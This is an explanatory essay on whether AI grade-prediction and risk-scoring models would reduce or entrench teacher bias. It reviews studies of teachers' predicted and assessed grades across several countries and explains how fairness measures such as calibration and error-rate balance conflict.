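# Would AI grade prediction reduce or entrench teacher bias?

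## What grade prediction is and why it might change teacher bias

Grade prediction means forecasting a student's result in a future exam. Teachers have long done this by judgement. Statistical models do it using the records of earlier students, and developers increasingly build these models with machine learning, in which a computer works out from past cases how much weight to give each piece of information. The forecasts matter because universities use them to make offers, schools to set targets, and colleges to decide whom to help, all before the real result exists.

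Teacher bias here means a systematic difference in how teachers judge groups of students whose measured attainment is the same. A study of more than 350,000 students in England, which the University of Cambridge reported in 2026, found that teachers predicted higher A-level grades for girls than for boys who went on to get the same results. A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18. Some people expect an AI model to be fairer because it forms no impression of a student's manner in class. But developers usually train such models on what schools have recorded about earlier students.

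### Four tasks that look alike

A predicted grade is a forecast of a later exam grade, but organisations define it differently. *Predicted grades*, guidance from the UK university applications service UCAS, defines it as the grade a school believes an applicant is likely to achieve "in positive circumstances". The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs an international school-leaving diploma, asks teachers for the grade a student is most likely to get. The UCAS definition is somewhat optimistic, so predictions would exceed results even if every teacher followed it exactly. In 2025, around half of UK 18-year-olds were predicted AAA or better, while 26% of accepted applicants achieved those grades, though the two groups are not quite the same.

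Teachers in England also predict grades for GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. FFT Education Datalab's *Prediction accuracy at Key Stage 4* (2025) compared about a million of these predictions with the results, for 140,000 pupils in 740 schools. In almost every subject, the average prediction was within a quarter of a grade of the average result. However, in all but four subjects, most individual predictions were wrong. Some of these errors arise because exam marking is unreliable in subjects such as English. Accurate averages can hide a lot of individual error, and bias depends on which pupils the errors affect.

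Awarding a grade without an exam differs from predicting one, because no exam follows to correct a mistake. This happened again in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East stopped exams in several countries. Gulf News' *Non-exam grades for UAE Diploma and Career-related Programme students* reports that the United Arab Emirates government decided that IB students would not sit their exams. According to International Baccalaureate's *The approach to IB DP/CP awarding for schools in conflict-impacted countries* (2026), IB examiners marked every student's coursework, and the teacher's predicted grade was converted into a mark that replaced the exam and made up 55 to 80% of the total. In a normal year, the predicted grade does not count towards the final grade.

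Other exam bodies responded differently. Cambridge International offered grades based on a portfolio of students' work, according to UCAS's *Guidance from awarding bodies on examination disruption in the Middle East*. The English exam board AQA told schools that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, regards teacher-assessed grades (final grades that teachers award in place of exam results) as a remedy only for system-wide disruption, not regional disruption.

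Marking means judging work that already exists. Large language models now do some of it, and they tend to give essays higher marks than human markers do, according to research covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate work if they review the output, while the University of Sydney bars AI marks from summative assessment, which counts towards a final result, according to Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (November 2026). A marking tool can be biased too, but it works from the essay, whereas a forecasting model typically works from data about the student. Marks matter to the forecasting model mainly because that data may include them.

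The remaining task is risk scoring, in which a model estimates the chance that a student will fail, drop out or not graduate on time. An early-warning system is software that passes risk scores or flags to schools so that they can help early. Some English systems make longer-range predictions about whether a young person will end up "NEET" (not in education, employment or training). Youth Futures Foundation's *NEET Prevention through Early Risk Identification* (2026) presents one that scores pupils from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to spend at least one 12-month spell out of education and work between the ages of 16 and 24.

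An overly pessimistic prediction has different consequences in these tasks. A predicted grade that is too low can lose an applicant a university offer. A risk score that overstates a pupil's risk may lead to unnecessary mentoring or an undeserved label.

### How a prediction model is built

The data organisation FFT supplies English schools with a fairly simple model. FFT Education Datalab's *A quick overview of FFT estimates for secondary schools* (2022) describes it in enough detail to follow every step.

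1. Collect the records of past students whose results are known. For the 2022 version FFT took pupils who sat GCSEs in 2019, the last exams before the pandemic.
2. Choose the inputs, the pieces of information about each student from which the model will make its prediction. FFT uses attainment at the end of primary school, gender, month of birth and the GCSE subject.
3. Choose the label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. Here it is the GCSE grade.
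4. Train the model, which means finding the weights on the inputs that best reproduce the labels of the past students.
5. Feed in a current pupil's inputs and read off a score. FFT's model gives a chance for each possible grade, and the headline estimate is the midpoint of that distribution.
6. Retrain when newer results arrive, so that the model keeps up with changes in exams and pupils.

The method in step 4 is multinomial logistic regression. For a pupil with inputs *x*, the chance of grade *k* is

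P(grade *k* | *x*) = exp(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ·*x*) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ·*x*)

where the sum runs over all the grades. Each grade has its own constant *a* and its own set of weights *b*, and dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to one. Training picks the constants and weights under which the grades that past pupils really got come out as probable as possible. Nobody writes a rule saying how much a reading score should count. More elaborate machine-learning models replace the formula with something more flexible, but the steps stay the same.

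Such a model distinguishes between pupils better when its inputs correlate more strongly with the label. FFT Education Datalab puts the correlation between primary-school results and GCSE grades at around 0.8 in maths and 0.6 in art and drama. In a plain linear model, a pupil one standard deviation above average at 11 would have a forecast 0.8 standard deviations above average in maths but only 0.6 in art. Forecasts bunch closer to the average when the correlation is weaker, and this most disadvantages pupils who will do exceptionally well.

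In steps 2 and 3, people make the choices that matter for fairness. FFT's model gives two pupils with the same prior attainment, gender and birth date the same estimate in a subject, whatever their home circumstances and whatever anyone expects of them. As a result, pupils from some groups fall short of their estimates more often than others, which is one reason FFT says the estimates "should not be thought of as predictions". If poorer pupils tend to fall short, adding family income as an input would bring the estimates closer to the results by giving a poor child a lower figure than a rich child with identical marks. Teachers' opinions also have some influence on the present model. Although the label is an exam grade, the primary-school attainment among the inputs includes a teacher's assessment of the child's writing.

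A model of college success has a different label and far more inputs. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) describes models trained on a nationally representative American survey. The label was whether a student who had ever attended a four-year university earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. The inputs included test scores, first-year college grades, native language, family composition and parents' education.

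### Where forecasts matter now

In England, teachers still make the grade predictions that universities see. UCAS wants these predictions to be "objective and data-driven" but also to reflect professional judgement, and asks schools to tell students their likely predictions in time to inform where they apply. Universities then make offers months before the exams and confirm places once results are out. Predictions are usually too high. In a sample that UCAS modelled, more than eight in ten applicants had predictions above the grades they achieved, and those who fell three or more grades short were much more likely to miss their first-choice course. The government consulted in 2020 on delaying admissions until after results, which would have made predictions largely unnecessary, but decided against it.

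Dutch and German teachers make a different kind of forecast much earlier, called a track recommendation, about which type of secondary school, academic or vocational, a child should enter. In the Netherlands, every pupil also takes a national test in the last year of primary school, and the school can raise the recommendation after a good result. The Dutch education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), reports that about 28% of pupils test above their teacher's preliminary recommendation. Schools raised the recommendation in 71% of eligible cases in 2024–25, up from less than 30% before the rules changed.

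The German state of Baden-Württemberg now has a similar double route into the Gymnasium, the academic track. According to Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Übergang von der Grundschule in die weiterführenden Schularten* (2026), a child needs either the teachers' recommendation or a sufficient score in a state test called Kompass 4. A child with neither can take a further aptitude test, which decides whether they qualify. Unlike prediction models, these tests measure what a child can do now, but they show governments using a second, standardised judgement alongside the teacher's, as they would with a model.

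Models that forecast attainment are already widely used, though mostly to inform decisions indirectly. FFT's *Target setting for secondary schools* says that thousands of schools have relied on its estimates. Schools can base targets on average national progress or on progress in the top 20% or top 5% of schools, so a pupil's target may be well above the model's forecast.

In 2026 the International Baccalaureate gave a cruder forecast more influence. For each school and subject, it used the previous three years' grades to calculate how many of each grade the 2026 class would get at the same rates. In its example, a school's history students had earned 10 grade 7s, 50 grade 5s and 30 grade 4s over those years. The recommended distribution for a class of 28 was then four 7s, sixteen 5s and eight 4s, rounded in favour of the higher grades. Teachers decided which student got which grade, and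 could exceed the distribution if they had evidence to support doing so.

Risk scores have gone furthest into official use. In England, the Department for Education has given all local authorities a tool that scores young people on their risk of becoming NEET. Schools Week reported that it combines data such as attendance, special educational needs, mental health needs and time in care. The department's guidance, *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach* (updated July 2026), tells schools to supplement the scores with what staff know of each pupil. The 0-to-100 index is a separate, newer model. NatCen's *NEET Risk Index* (2026) explains that the developers used only data the state already collects so that the model could run across the whole country.

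American colleges use predictions to decide which students to contact with offers of support and, in some cases, how to distribute financial aid. Gándara and Anahideh list swipes of student ID cards among the data used. In schools, the boldest use is Nevada's. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* describes a machine-learned score from the company Infinite Campus that uses 75 factors to rate each pupil's likelihood of graduating. The company keeps the factors' weights secret. Race and gender were originally included but have since been removed. Nevada pays schools extra for pupils in the lowest fifth of scores, and when it adopted this definition, the number it counted as at risk fell from about 288,000 to 63,000 in a year. The score was still in use in May 2026, when a state commission was due to reconsider it. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students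 Reduced to Triage*, by Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposes the system, says no other state allocates funding this way.

### The two arguments

The case that prediction would **reduce** teacher bias has four premises.

1. *Teachers' judgements contain systematic gaps.* The gap between girls and boys in A-level predictions is one candidate.
2. *Developers can train a model on a yardstick free of those gaps.* The obvious choice is an exam under blind marking, where the marker does not know who the student is. Baden-Württemberg's ministry reasons in a similar way about its state test, which Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Kompass 4* calls a second, objective route to the Gymnasium.
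3. *The model's own errors are smaller than teachers' errors, or fall less unequally.* *Grade expectations*, a study of UK university applicants, reports that machine learning on past attainment improved on teachers' predictions, though substantial inaccuracies remained.
4. *Teachers will follow the model where it is right.* Otherwise a better forecast sits on a screen and changes nothing.

This argument depends on all four steps. If they hold, a student whose teacher would have underrated her gets a forecast closer to what she can do, and somebody acts on it.

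The case that prediction would **entrench** bias also has four.

1. *Models learn from records that teachers wrote.* Grades, behaviour notes and track recommendations all carry the judgement of the person who entered them. Gándara and Anahideh argue more broadly that algorithms find the patterns of past inequality in historical data and carry them into new predictions.
2. *The models' errors fall on the same students.* The models in *Grade expectations* underpredicted high achievers from state schools and pupils of low socio-economic status.
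3. *Predictions alter outcomes.* A forecast can change which course a student enters, what help she gets or how hard she tries, and the result then becomes data for the next model. This is a feedback loop.
4. *Nobody effectively checks the models or answers for them.* Many American school districts lack the capacity to evaluate what vendors claim, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. Shauna Knox, a former US Department of Education specialist writing in The Hechinger Report in September 2026, adds that no state requires districts to test AI tools for bias before buying them.

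A model that only repeated teachers' mistakes would leave students roughly where they are today. The stronger claim, that grade prediction would entrench bias, depends on predictions helping to cause the grades they predict, with nobody in a position to notice.

Both sides assume that teachers are biased, so evidence of that bias does not favour either. They disagree most sharply about what the models learn from, but they may have different models in mind. For example, one side may be thinking of a model that predicts blind-marked exam results from earlier exams, and the other of a model that predicts teachers' grades from teachers' notes.

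## What teacher bias is and how large it is

A teacher is biased only if her predictions differ systematically between groups of students with the same measured attainment. If her predictions are a grade too high as often as they are a grade too low, and equally so for every group, she is inaccurate but not biased.

Such a gap can have several causes. One is prejudice, where a teacher holds a low opinion of a group regardless of the evidence. Another is what economists call statistical discrimination, where a teacher who knows little about a student relies on the average for similar students. Suppose boys at a school usually write worse essays than girls. A teacher who has barely seen a new boy's writing will make smaller errors on average if she guesses low, but she will underrate every boy who writes well. Teachers may also reward something an exam does not measure, such as steady work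 in class. Or the exam may measure attainment badly, in which case part of the gap may not be real.

Which of these is at work matters for AI prediction, because a model has no feelings about a group but may use group averages more thoroughly than any teacher. FFT's model of GCSE results uses them whenever it gives different estimates to a boy and a girl with the same primary-school marks.

### Identical work under different names

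Researchers can isolate the effect of a student's identity by giving teachers identical work and randomly varying the clues to who wrote it. If the marks differ by more than chance would explain, the clues must have caused the difference.

In an experiment described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (2021), David Quinn of the University of Southern California asked 1,549 American teachers to rate a short account of a weekend in a second-grader's handwriting. Each teacher read one of two versions, in which the boy's brother was named either Dashawn or Connor to suggest a Black or a white family. The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of grade level. About 35% rated the "Connor" version at grade level or higher, against 30% for "Dashawn", a difference of 4.7 percentage points before rounding.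 They then rated the same text with a four-point rubric for how well the writer recounted an event. About 37% of the teachers who read each version gave it one of the top two ratings.

The rubric may have worked because it left less to interpretation. However, it also always came second, had fewer points and covered only one aspect of the writing, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes, with a reaction-time test and a question about how warmly they felt towards each group. On average the teachers associated white students more readily with competence, but those with stronger associations did not show a larger gap in their marks. Only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the reaction-time test, so the study could have missed a modest link between these associations and marks. Even so, a gap in marks is weak evidence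 about what any particular teacher feels.

A French experiment suggests that bias depends on the kind of judgement. In 2025, according to *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, 631 teachers marked an essay by a fictitious student, whose name suggested either French or North African origin, and recommended an academic track. The marks did not differ by origin, but teachers made less favourable track recommendations for students with North African names and thought they had less potential. These findings are preliminary, but if they hold, they matter more for prediction than for marking, because teachers have to guess at a student's potential but can look at the essay they are marking.

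Bias also depends on what teachers consider relevant when they predict how a child will do. *Tracking Procedures and Criteria and the SES Bias in Teacher Track Recommendations* (Geven, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 221 teachers in 69 Dutch schools. Teachers who put more weight on a child's home environment showed a stronger bias towards children of high socio-economic status. A teacher may sincerely believe that a child with little help at home will struggle on an academic track. This is closer to using group averages than to disliking poor children, but the child still gets the lower recommendation.

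These experiments are good at establishing a cause but poor at measuring how large its effect usually is. The teachers are judging pupils they don't know, with little information and nothing at stake. They know far more about their own pupils, so they should rely less on group averages. But they may also have formed a firm view of a pupil that no rubric would change. Quinn's estimate of 4.7 points could therefore be too high or too low for a real classroom.

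### Teachers' grades against anonymous exams

Researchers usually study real grades by comparing them with results from a blind-marked exam. If girls do better relative to boys in their teachers' grades than in the exam, researchers attribute the difference to the teachers. This assumes that grades and exams measure the same skills, and do so equally well for both groups. *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2025) points out that girls may be better at spoken work, which only the teacher hears, or may do worse under exam pressure. In either case, an unbiased teacher would appear to favour them.

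Using this method, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) find in *Discrimination in Grading?* that teachers in Germany favour ethnic minority pupils. In their 2024 version, which covers more than 80,000 pupils in each subject, minority pupils (those born abroad or with a parent born abroad) scored 0.62 standard deviations below other pupils on an anonymous test of German. The gap in teachers' grades was 0.26 standard deviations smaller. In maths, the test gap was 0.46 standard deviations, and the gap in teachers' grades was 0.20 smaller.

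Bredtmann and colleagues found that minority pupils do relatively better in teachers' grades than in the test partly because a written test in German penalises pupils with weaker German more than everyday classwork does. The advantage was smaller among minority pupils who spoke only German at home, but it remained, and it also appeared in English lessons. Teachers who said they demanded less of weaker pupils narrowed the gap in German by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for other teachers. Poorer pupils without a migration background also did relatively better in teachers' grades. The researchers conclude that many teachers adjust their standards to make up for disadvantage.

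The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because the researchers rescaled grades and test scores to have the same spread. Teachers' grades may vary for reasons unrelated to origin, such as effort or a teacher's strictness. After rescaling, this variation would make the gap in grades between any two groups look smaller, even if teachers favoured neither. When the researchers compared classmates with the same test score and similar families, minority pupils' grades were higher by only 0.03 standard deviations in German and 0.05 in maths. Those figures are probably too low because of error in the test scores, which the next part explains.

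England cancelled its exams in 2020, and 95% of final GCSE grades came directly from schools. *Stereotyping and ethnicity gaps in teacher assigned grades* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2024) compared that year's results with those of different pupils in years with exams. In 2020, ethnic minority pupils did better relative to White British pupils in maths and worse in English. The relative gain in maths was 10 to 20% of a grade and the relative loss in English was about 7%, according to the researchers' later summary, *How do teacher-assessed grades differ from exam grades for ethnic minority students?* (2025).

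If minority pupils simply did worse in exams than in class, teachers' grades should have helped them in both subjects, but the changes went in opposite directions. Burn and colleagues also checked whether the 2020 pupils were different. Earlier results suggested that minority pupils in that year would do slightly better in both subjects, which cannot explain the fall in English. Trends since 2017 explained about a fifth of the change for a few groups and none of it for most. The researchers think that teachers held different stereotypes for different subjects, but they don't attribute the whole change to stereotypes because the data don't record what teachers believed.

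Predicted grades are harder to interpret because teachers make them months before the exam. Konstantina Maragkou and George Leckie's study of A-level predictions, reported by the University of Cambridge, covers ten subjects and university applicants from 2017 to 2019. It found an average advantage for girls of between a tenth and a fifth of a grade, such as 0.17 in physics and 0.13 in sociology. Depending on the subject, teachers were 15 to 41% less likely to underpredict girls' grades than boys'. Family background, ethnicity, class size and school did not account for the difference.

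The answer can change with the way one compares the students. An earlier draft by Maragkou, *Tracing the Origins of Gender Bias in Teacher Grading*, gives averages on a scale from 1 for an E to 6 for an A*:

| Subject | Group | Average predicted | Average achieved | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Boys | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| Psychology | Girls | 4.30 | 3.53 | 0.77 |
| Physics | Boys | 4.59 | 3.64 | 0.95 |
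| Physics | Girls | 4.74 | 3.59 | 1.15 |

In psychology, teachers overpredicted boys by more than girls overall, but they gave girls higher predictions than boys who got the same result. This is because teachers overpredict most at the bottom of the scale, where a prediction has little room to be too low, and more of the boys ended up there. In physics, teachers overpredicted girls by more than boys on both comparisons. They expected girls to do better than boys, but girls did slightly worse.

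Maragkou and Leckie then also matched students on their earlier exam results, including English for students taking STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and maths, here including economics) and maths for the others. The girls' advantage fell by about 70% outside STEM, and within STEM it became an advantage for boys. Girls taking these subjects had better GCSEs overall, and the researchers suggest that a good all-round impression may have raised teachers' expectations in every subject. In Maragkou (2025), *Gender gaps in teacher grades for university admissions*, the gap barely changed when she allowed for two other possible explanations, applications to selective universities and behaviour (measured by rough indicators).

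These comparisons measure different things. If a girl and a boy both got a B in physics, but her GCSEs pointed to an A and his to a B, a teacher who looked only at GCSEs would have predicted her the higher grade without considering gender. But girls' better GCSEs did not lead to better physics results on average, so that teacher would have been too generous to girls as a group. The boys' advantage after matching isn't clear evidence of prejudice either, because the same averages imply that boys did better in physics than girls with equally good GCSEs, and teachers may have come to expect this.

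Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* reports that some teachers think boys are more likely to make a last-minute push before exams, which is hard to include in a forecast. If these teachers are right, some predictions for boys were fair when teachers made them but too low by the summer.

### How an imperfect test creates a gap

Luck also affects exam results. A pupil may guess well, sleep badly or get a question she practised the day before. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2025) shows that this luck can make an unbiased teacher appear to favour better-off children.

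Suppose children from richer families average 105 on a test and children from poorer families average 95. Within each group, 90% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in ability (this share is called the test's reliability) and 10% is luck. Now suppose a child from each group scores 100.

- The rich child is 5 points below her group's average. On average a tenth of such a shortfall is bad luck, so the best estimate of her real ability is 100.5.
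- The poor child is 5 points above his group's average. On average a tenth of that is good luck, so the best estimate of his real ability is 99.5.

If rich children's real ability is on average one point higher than that of poor children with the same scores, a teacher who knew every child's real ability and rated on nothing else would rate the rich children one point higher on average. A researcher who could see only the scores would report a one-point bias against the poor children.

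In general,

apparent gap = true gap + *γ* × *δ* × (1 − *λ*)

where *δ* is the amount by which ability rises with family income, *γ* is the effect of ability on the teacher's judgement, and *λ* is the test's reliability. The extra term disappears if the test is perfect or if the groups do not differ in ability.

Van Huizen and his co-authors applied this to track recommendations for 148,019 Dutch pupils. Among pupils with the same score on a fifth-grade test, those whose parents earned one standard deviation more were 2.8 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation for the college track or higher. The researchers estimated the test's reliability at 0.88, based on how well pupils' mid-year results predicted their end-of-year results. With *γ* at 0.433 and *δ* at 0.229, the extra term is 0.433 × 0.229 × (1 − 0.88), or about 1.2 percentage points, which leaves a gap of 1.6 points.

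A standard alternative, which uses the mid-year test as a second measurement of the same ability, also gave 1.6 points. The third method used tests going back to second grade to estimate how closely two tests would agree if pupils took them almost at the same time. This gave a reliability of 0.90 and a remaining gap of 1.8 points. Across the three methods, error in the test explains 35 to 43% of the original gap. The test was about as reliable as well-known exams such as the American SAT, which normally have reliabilities near 0.9.

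This correction may go too far. It assumes that teachers respond to a child's real ability and ignore the luck in the scores. But Dutch teachers see these scores before writing their recommendations, and 85% of those in one survey said they gave test results considerable weight or more. If a teacher relies on a lucky score, the child's recommendation benefits from that luck too, and the correction subtracts too much. On the other hand, the remaining 1.6 to 1.8 points may not all be bias, because Dutch recommendations can legitimately reflect motivation and behaviour in class, which may differ by family income.

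The error always exaggerates gaps that disadvantage the group with lower test scores and hides gaps that favour it. Van Huizen and colleagues cite three earlier studies, from Brazil and the United States, in which correcting for the error greatly reduced or reversed the gaps. Bredtmann and colleagues report that in one of these, by Maria Zhu, American teachers rated Black students higher than white students with the same attainment after this correction.

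This objection therefore applies less to the German finding than to the Dutch one, because German teachers favoured the lower-scoring group. The overall pattern of the English gap between girls and boys also stayed the same when Maragkou corrected for error in A-level results. Girls' advantage grew slightly in subjects where they tend to score lower, such as chemistry and maths, and shrank in subjects where they tend to score higher, such as psychology.

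### Students on either side of a grade boundary

A newer method tests for teacher bias without comparing teachers' grades with exam results. In 2020, schools in England had to give each A-level student a grade in every subject and rank the students within each grade. Within a class, the lowest-ranked A student and the highest-ranked B student should be almost equally good. If teachers are unbiased, girls should be about as common just above grade boundaries as just below them.

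*Measuring systematic gaps in teacher judgement* (Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues, 2026) found that girls and white students were more common just above a grade boundary than just below it. In slides from May 2025, Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues reported that girls made up 50.8% of students just below a boundary and 54.0% of those just above. After allowing for overall GCSE results, the difference was 2.3 percentage points for girls and 1.2 for white students. The grades also affected university entry, as students just above a boundary were about 2 percentage points more likely to get a place.

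Teachers choose where each boundary goes, so these differences could arise without bias. They may put a boundary where there is a clear drop in quality, and if girls in the class are stronger on average, more of them will be just above it. The researchers controlled for GCSE results, but GCSEs are an imperfect guide to A-level work. When they added GCSE grades in the same subject, for the students who had them, the differences were still 2.4 points for girls and 1.3 for white students.

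The method can also miss bias. A teacher who thought every girl slightly better than she was would rank girls too high throughout the class. Girls just above and just below a boundary would benefit equally, with no sudden change between them. The method detects only extra generosity when a teacher decides who gets the higher grade, so the ranking could be more biased than a small difference at the boundary suggests.

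In the October 2025 summary of their paper, Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues wrote that teachers favoured higher-income students and girls. In the May 2026 version, they named girls and white students instead. Their earlier slides may show why the income result dropped out. They measured income by eligibility for free school meals, which in England go to children from poor families. Eligible students were 0.9 percentage points less common just above a boundary, but with the same-subject GCSE controls the difference fell to 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4, and could easily be due to chance.

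### Which gaps are consistent

The most consistent gap favours girls. *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021), a review for Ofqual, covered 22 studies that compared teachers' assessments with tests taken at about the same time. A slight advantage for girls was the most common result in England, and studies from Norway, the Netherlands, Israel and Sweden also found one. Terrier's *Boys Lag Behind* (2016) found the same among French middle-school teachers. Exceptions include some studies of English as a school subject in England, and the STEM predictions that Maragkou and Leckie studied, once they compared students with similar earlier results.

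Teachers' preference for good behaviour may explain some of girls' advantage. In an American study that Lee and Newton describe, the advantage almost vanished once researchers took account of how earlier teachers had rated the children's conduct. Under official guidance in England, teachers should disregard behaviour when predicting grades, so letting it influence them would still be a fault. It is less clear whether this would be a fault in a school report meant to reward effort.

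Teachers also tend to give lower assessments to pupils with special educational needs than to other pupils with the same test scores. Lee and Newton found this in nearly every analysis that included pupils with special educational needs. However, these pupils usually score lower on tests, so measurement error will exaggerate the gap. Schools may also coach them more intensively for the test, in which case their scores would overstate what they can do and an accurate teacher would seem harsh.

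Whether studies find bias for or against ethnic minority pupils depends on the country, the subject, the minority group and the statistical method. For every minority group, Lee and Newton found some studies showing bias against it and others showing bias in its favour. In one dataset from England, the statistical method alone changed the result. Teachers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to rate Indian pupils below their English test level than white pupils. The difference fell to 1.7 points when researchers compared pupils with the same test results, and to about zero when they also adjusted for characteristics such as gender and free school meals. When they compared pupils within the same school, teachers were 1.8 points *less* likely to underrate the Indian pupils. Indian pupils tended to go to schools that gave everyone lower assessments.

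Even for the same cohort, findings depend on how a study measures bias. The boundary study, which also covered the 2020 GCSE grades, found white pupils slightly more common just above grade boundaries. Burn and her co-authors found that minority pupils gained in maths that year. These results are compatible, because the first study measures who gets the benefit of the doubt and the second compares teachers' grades with exams. But neither supports a simple claim that teachers in England mark minority pupils down. Averages for whole groups can also hide differences within them. *Centre assessment grades in 2020* found only small relative differences between groups, but larger ones for combinations of characteristics.

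The direction of socio-economic bias seems to depend on the task. British studies of teacher assessment commonly find a gap against disadvantaged pupils, and the Dutch gap in track recommendations shrinks but remains after correction. But in Germany, teachers graded poorer pupils relatively generously. *Student Sociodemographic and School Type Differences in Teacher-Predicted vs. Achieved Grades* (2023) finds that predictions for English university applicants are also generally more optimistic for disadvantaged students. Earlier attainment, subjects and choice of course explain only part of this difference. The comparison with models covers how accurate these predictions are for the highest achievers.

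Most of these gaps are small compared with the errors in individual predictions, and published studies may overstate them. Lee and Newton warn that journals may prefer studies that find a gap to those that find none. Some of the statistically significant gaps come from datasets with more than a million pupils, where even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

Teachers' judgements therefore contain systematic gaps, most clearly by gender, which supports the first premise of the case for AI prediction. But a model that reproduced anonymous test results would not help the same groups everywhere. In England, it would probably lower many girls' forecasts relative to boys'. In Germany, if schools used it in place of teachers' grades, minority pupils would lose an advantage that their teachers now seem to give them.

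## When a prediction model counts as biased

Studies of teacher bias mostly compare students from different groups who have the same attainment. Audits of prediction models also use several other comparisons, and a model can look biased against a group on one measure and biased in its favour on another. Anyone who claims that a model is fairer than teachers therefore has to say which measure they mean.

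### Three measures and an example

Suppose a college uses a model to flag students who are likely to fail. One common measure of fairness is calibration, which means that students with the same score face the same risk whichever group they belong to:

P(fail | score *s*, group A) = P(fail | score *s*, group B), for every score *s*

The vertical bar means "among students with". *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the score must also match the actual failure rate. In each group, 60% of the students with a score of 60% must fail.

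Another measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of successful students whom the model wrongly flags. It is equal across groups if

P(flagged | succeed, group A) = P(flagged | succeed, group B)

The missed-case rate is the share of failing students whom the model does not flag. It is equal if

P(not flagged | fail, group A) = P(not flagged | fail, group B)

Calibration compares students who had the same score, whereas the two error rates compare students who had the same outcome. This sounds like a small difference, but it changes the answer. Take two groups of 1,000 students:

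| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then failed | 120 | 300 |
| Flagged, then succeeded | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged, then failed | 80 | 50 |
| Not flagged, then succeeded | 720 | 450 |
| Share of flagged students who failed | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged students who failed | 10% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 of 650 (31%) |
| Missed-case rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |

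The flag is calibrated because flagged students have the same risk of failing in both groups. But a student in group B who will succeed is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A, and a student in group A who will fail is almost three times as likely to be missed as one in group B.

Which group has the stronger complaint depends on what the college does with the flags. If it keeps flagged students out of a difficult course, the 200 capable students in group B lose most. If it gives flagged students tutors, the 80 students it missed in group A lose most. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, make the same point by contrasting academic probation with a personal tutor. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models* points out that unnecessary tutoring uses resources that other students need.

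Checking only that flags are equally reliable across groups is a weak test for bias. In an example from Kizilcec and Lee, 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A system flags every man, along with a few women chosen so that only 25% of those women drop out. Flagged men and flagged women are then equally likely to drop out, but nearly all the women who need help go without it.

Some researchers instead compare the share of each group that the model flags, which is 20% in group A and 50% in group B. By this measure, called statistical parity, the model would be biased even if every flag were correct, because group B fails more often.

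### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links these quantities. Let *p* be the share of a group that fails, *v* the share of its flagged students who fail, and *m* its missed-case rate. Then

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The formula follows from counting students. In a group of *N*, *pN* students fail and the model correctly flags (1 − *m*)*pN* of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* false alarms on average. Dividing the total false alarms by the (1 − *p*)*N* students who succeed gives the share of those students who are wrongly flagged. This is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%, for group A and 0.538 × 0.667 × 0.857, or 31%, for group B.

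If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false-alarm and missed-case rates cannot both match across the groups. A developer could equalise one of them, but the other would then differ.

Chouldechova wrote about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with that difference a tool with equally reliable high-risk scores had to have unequal error rates.

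Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without needing a cut-off for flags. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in the strict sense, students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and students who succeed also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups fail at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

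A short calculation shows why. Call the average score of failing students *x* and that of successful students *y*, and suppose that both are the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its failure rate *p*. So

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

If this is true for two different values of *p*, the bracket must be zero. Then *y* is zero and *x* is one, so every student who fails has a score of 100% and every student who succeeds has a score of 0%. In the example, where the scores are 60% and 10%, successful students average 15% in group A and 25% in group B.

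Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' failure rates are nearly equal. This limit applies to any algorithm, though a more accurate one reduces the conflict between the conditions.

The college could still insist on equal error rates. If it had no better information about its students, it could, for example, flag another 122 students in group A, picked at random from those with a 10% risk, and remove the flags from 114 students in group B with a 60% risk. Both groups would then have a false-alarm rate of 24% and a missed-case rate of 34%. But students in group B would lose their tutors to students in group A who were far less likely to fail. Flagged students would now have an average risk of 41% in group A and 60% in group B.

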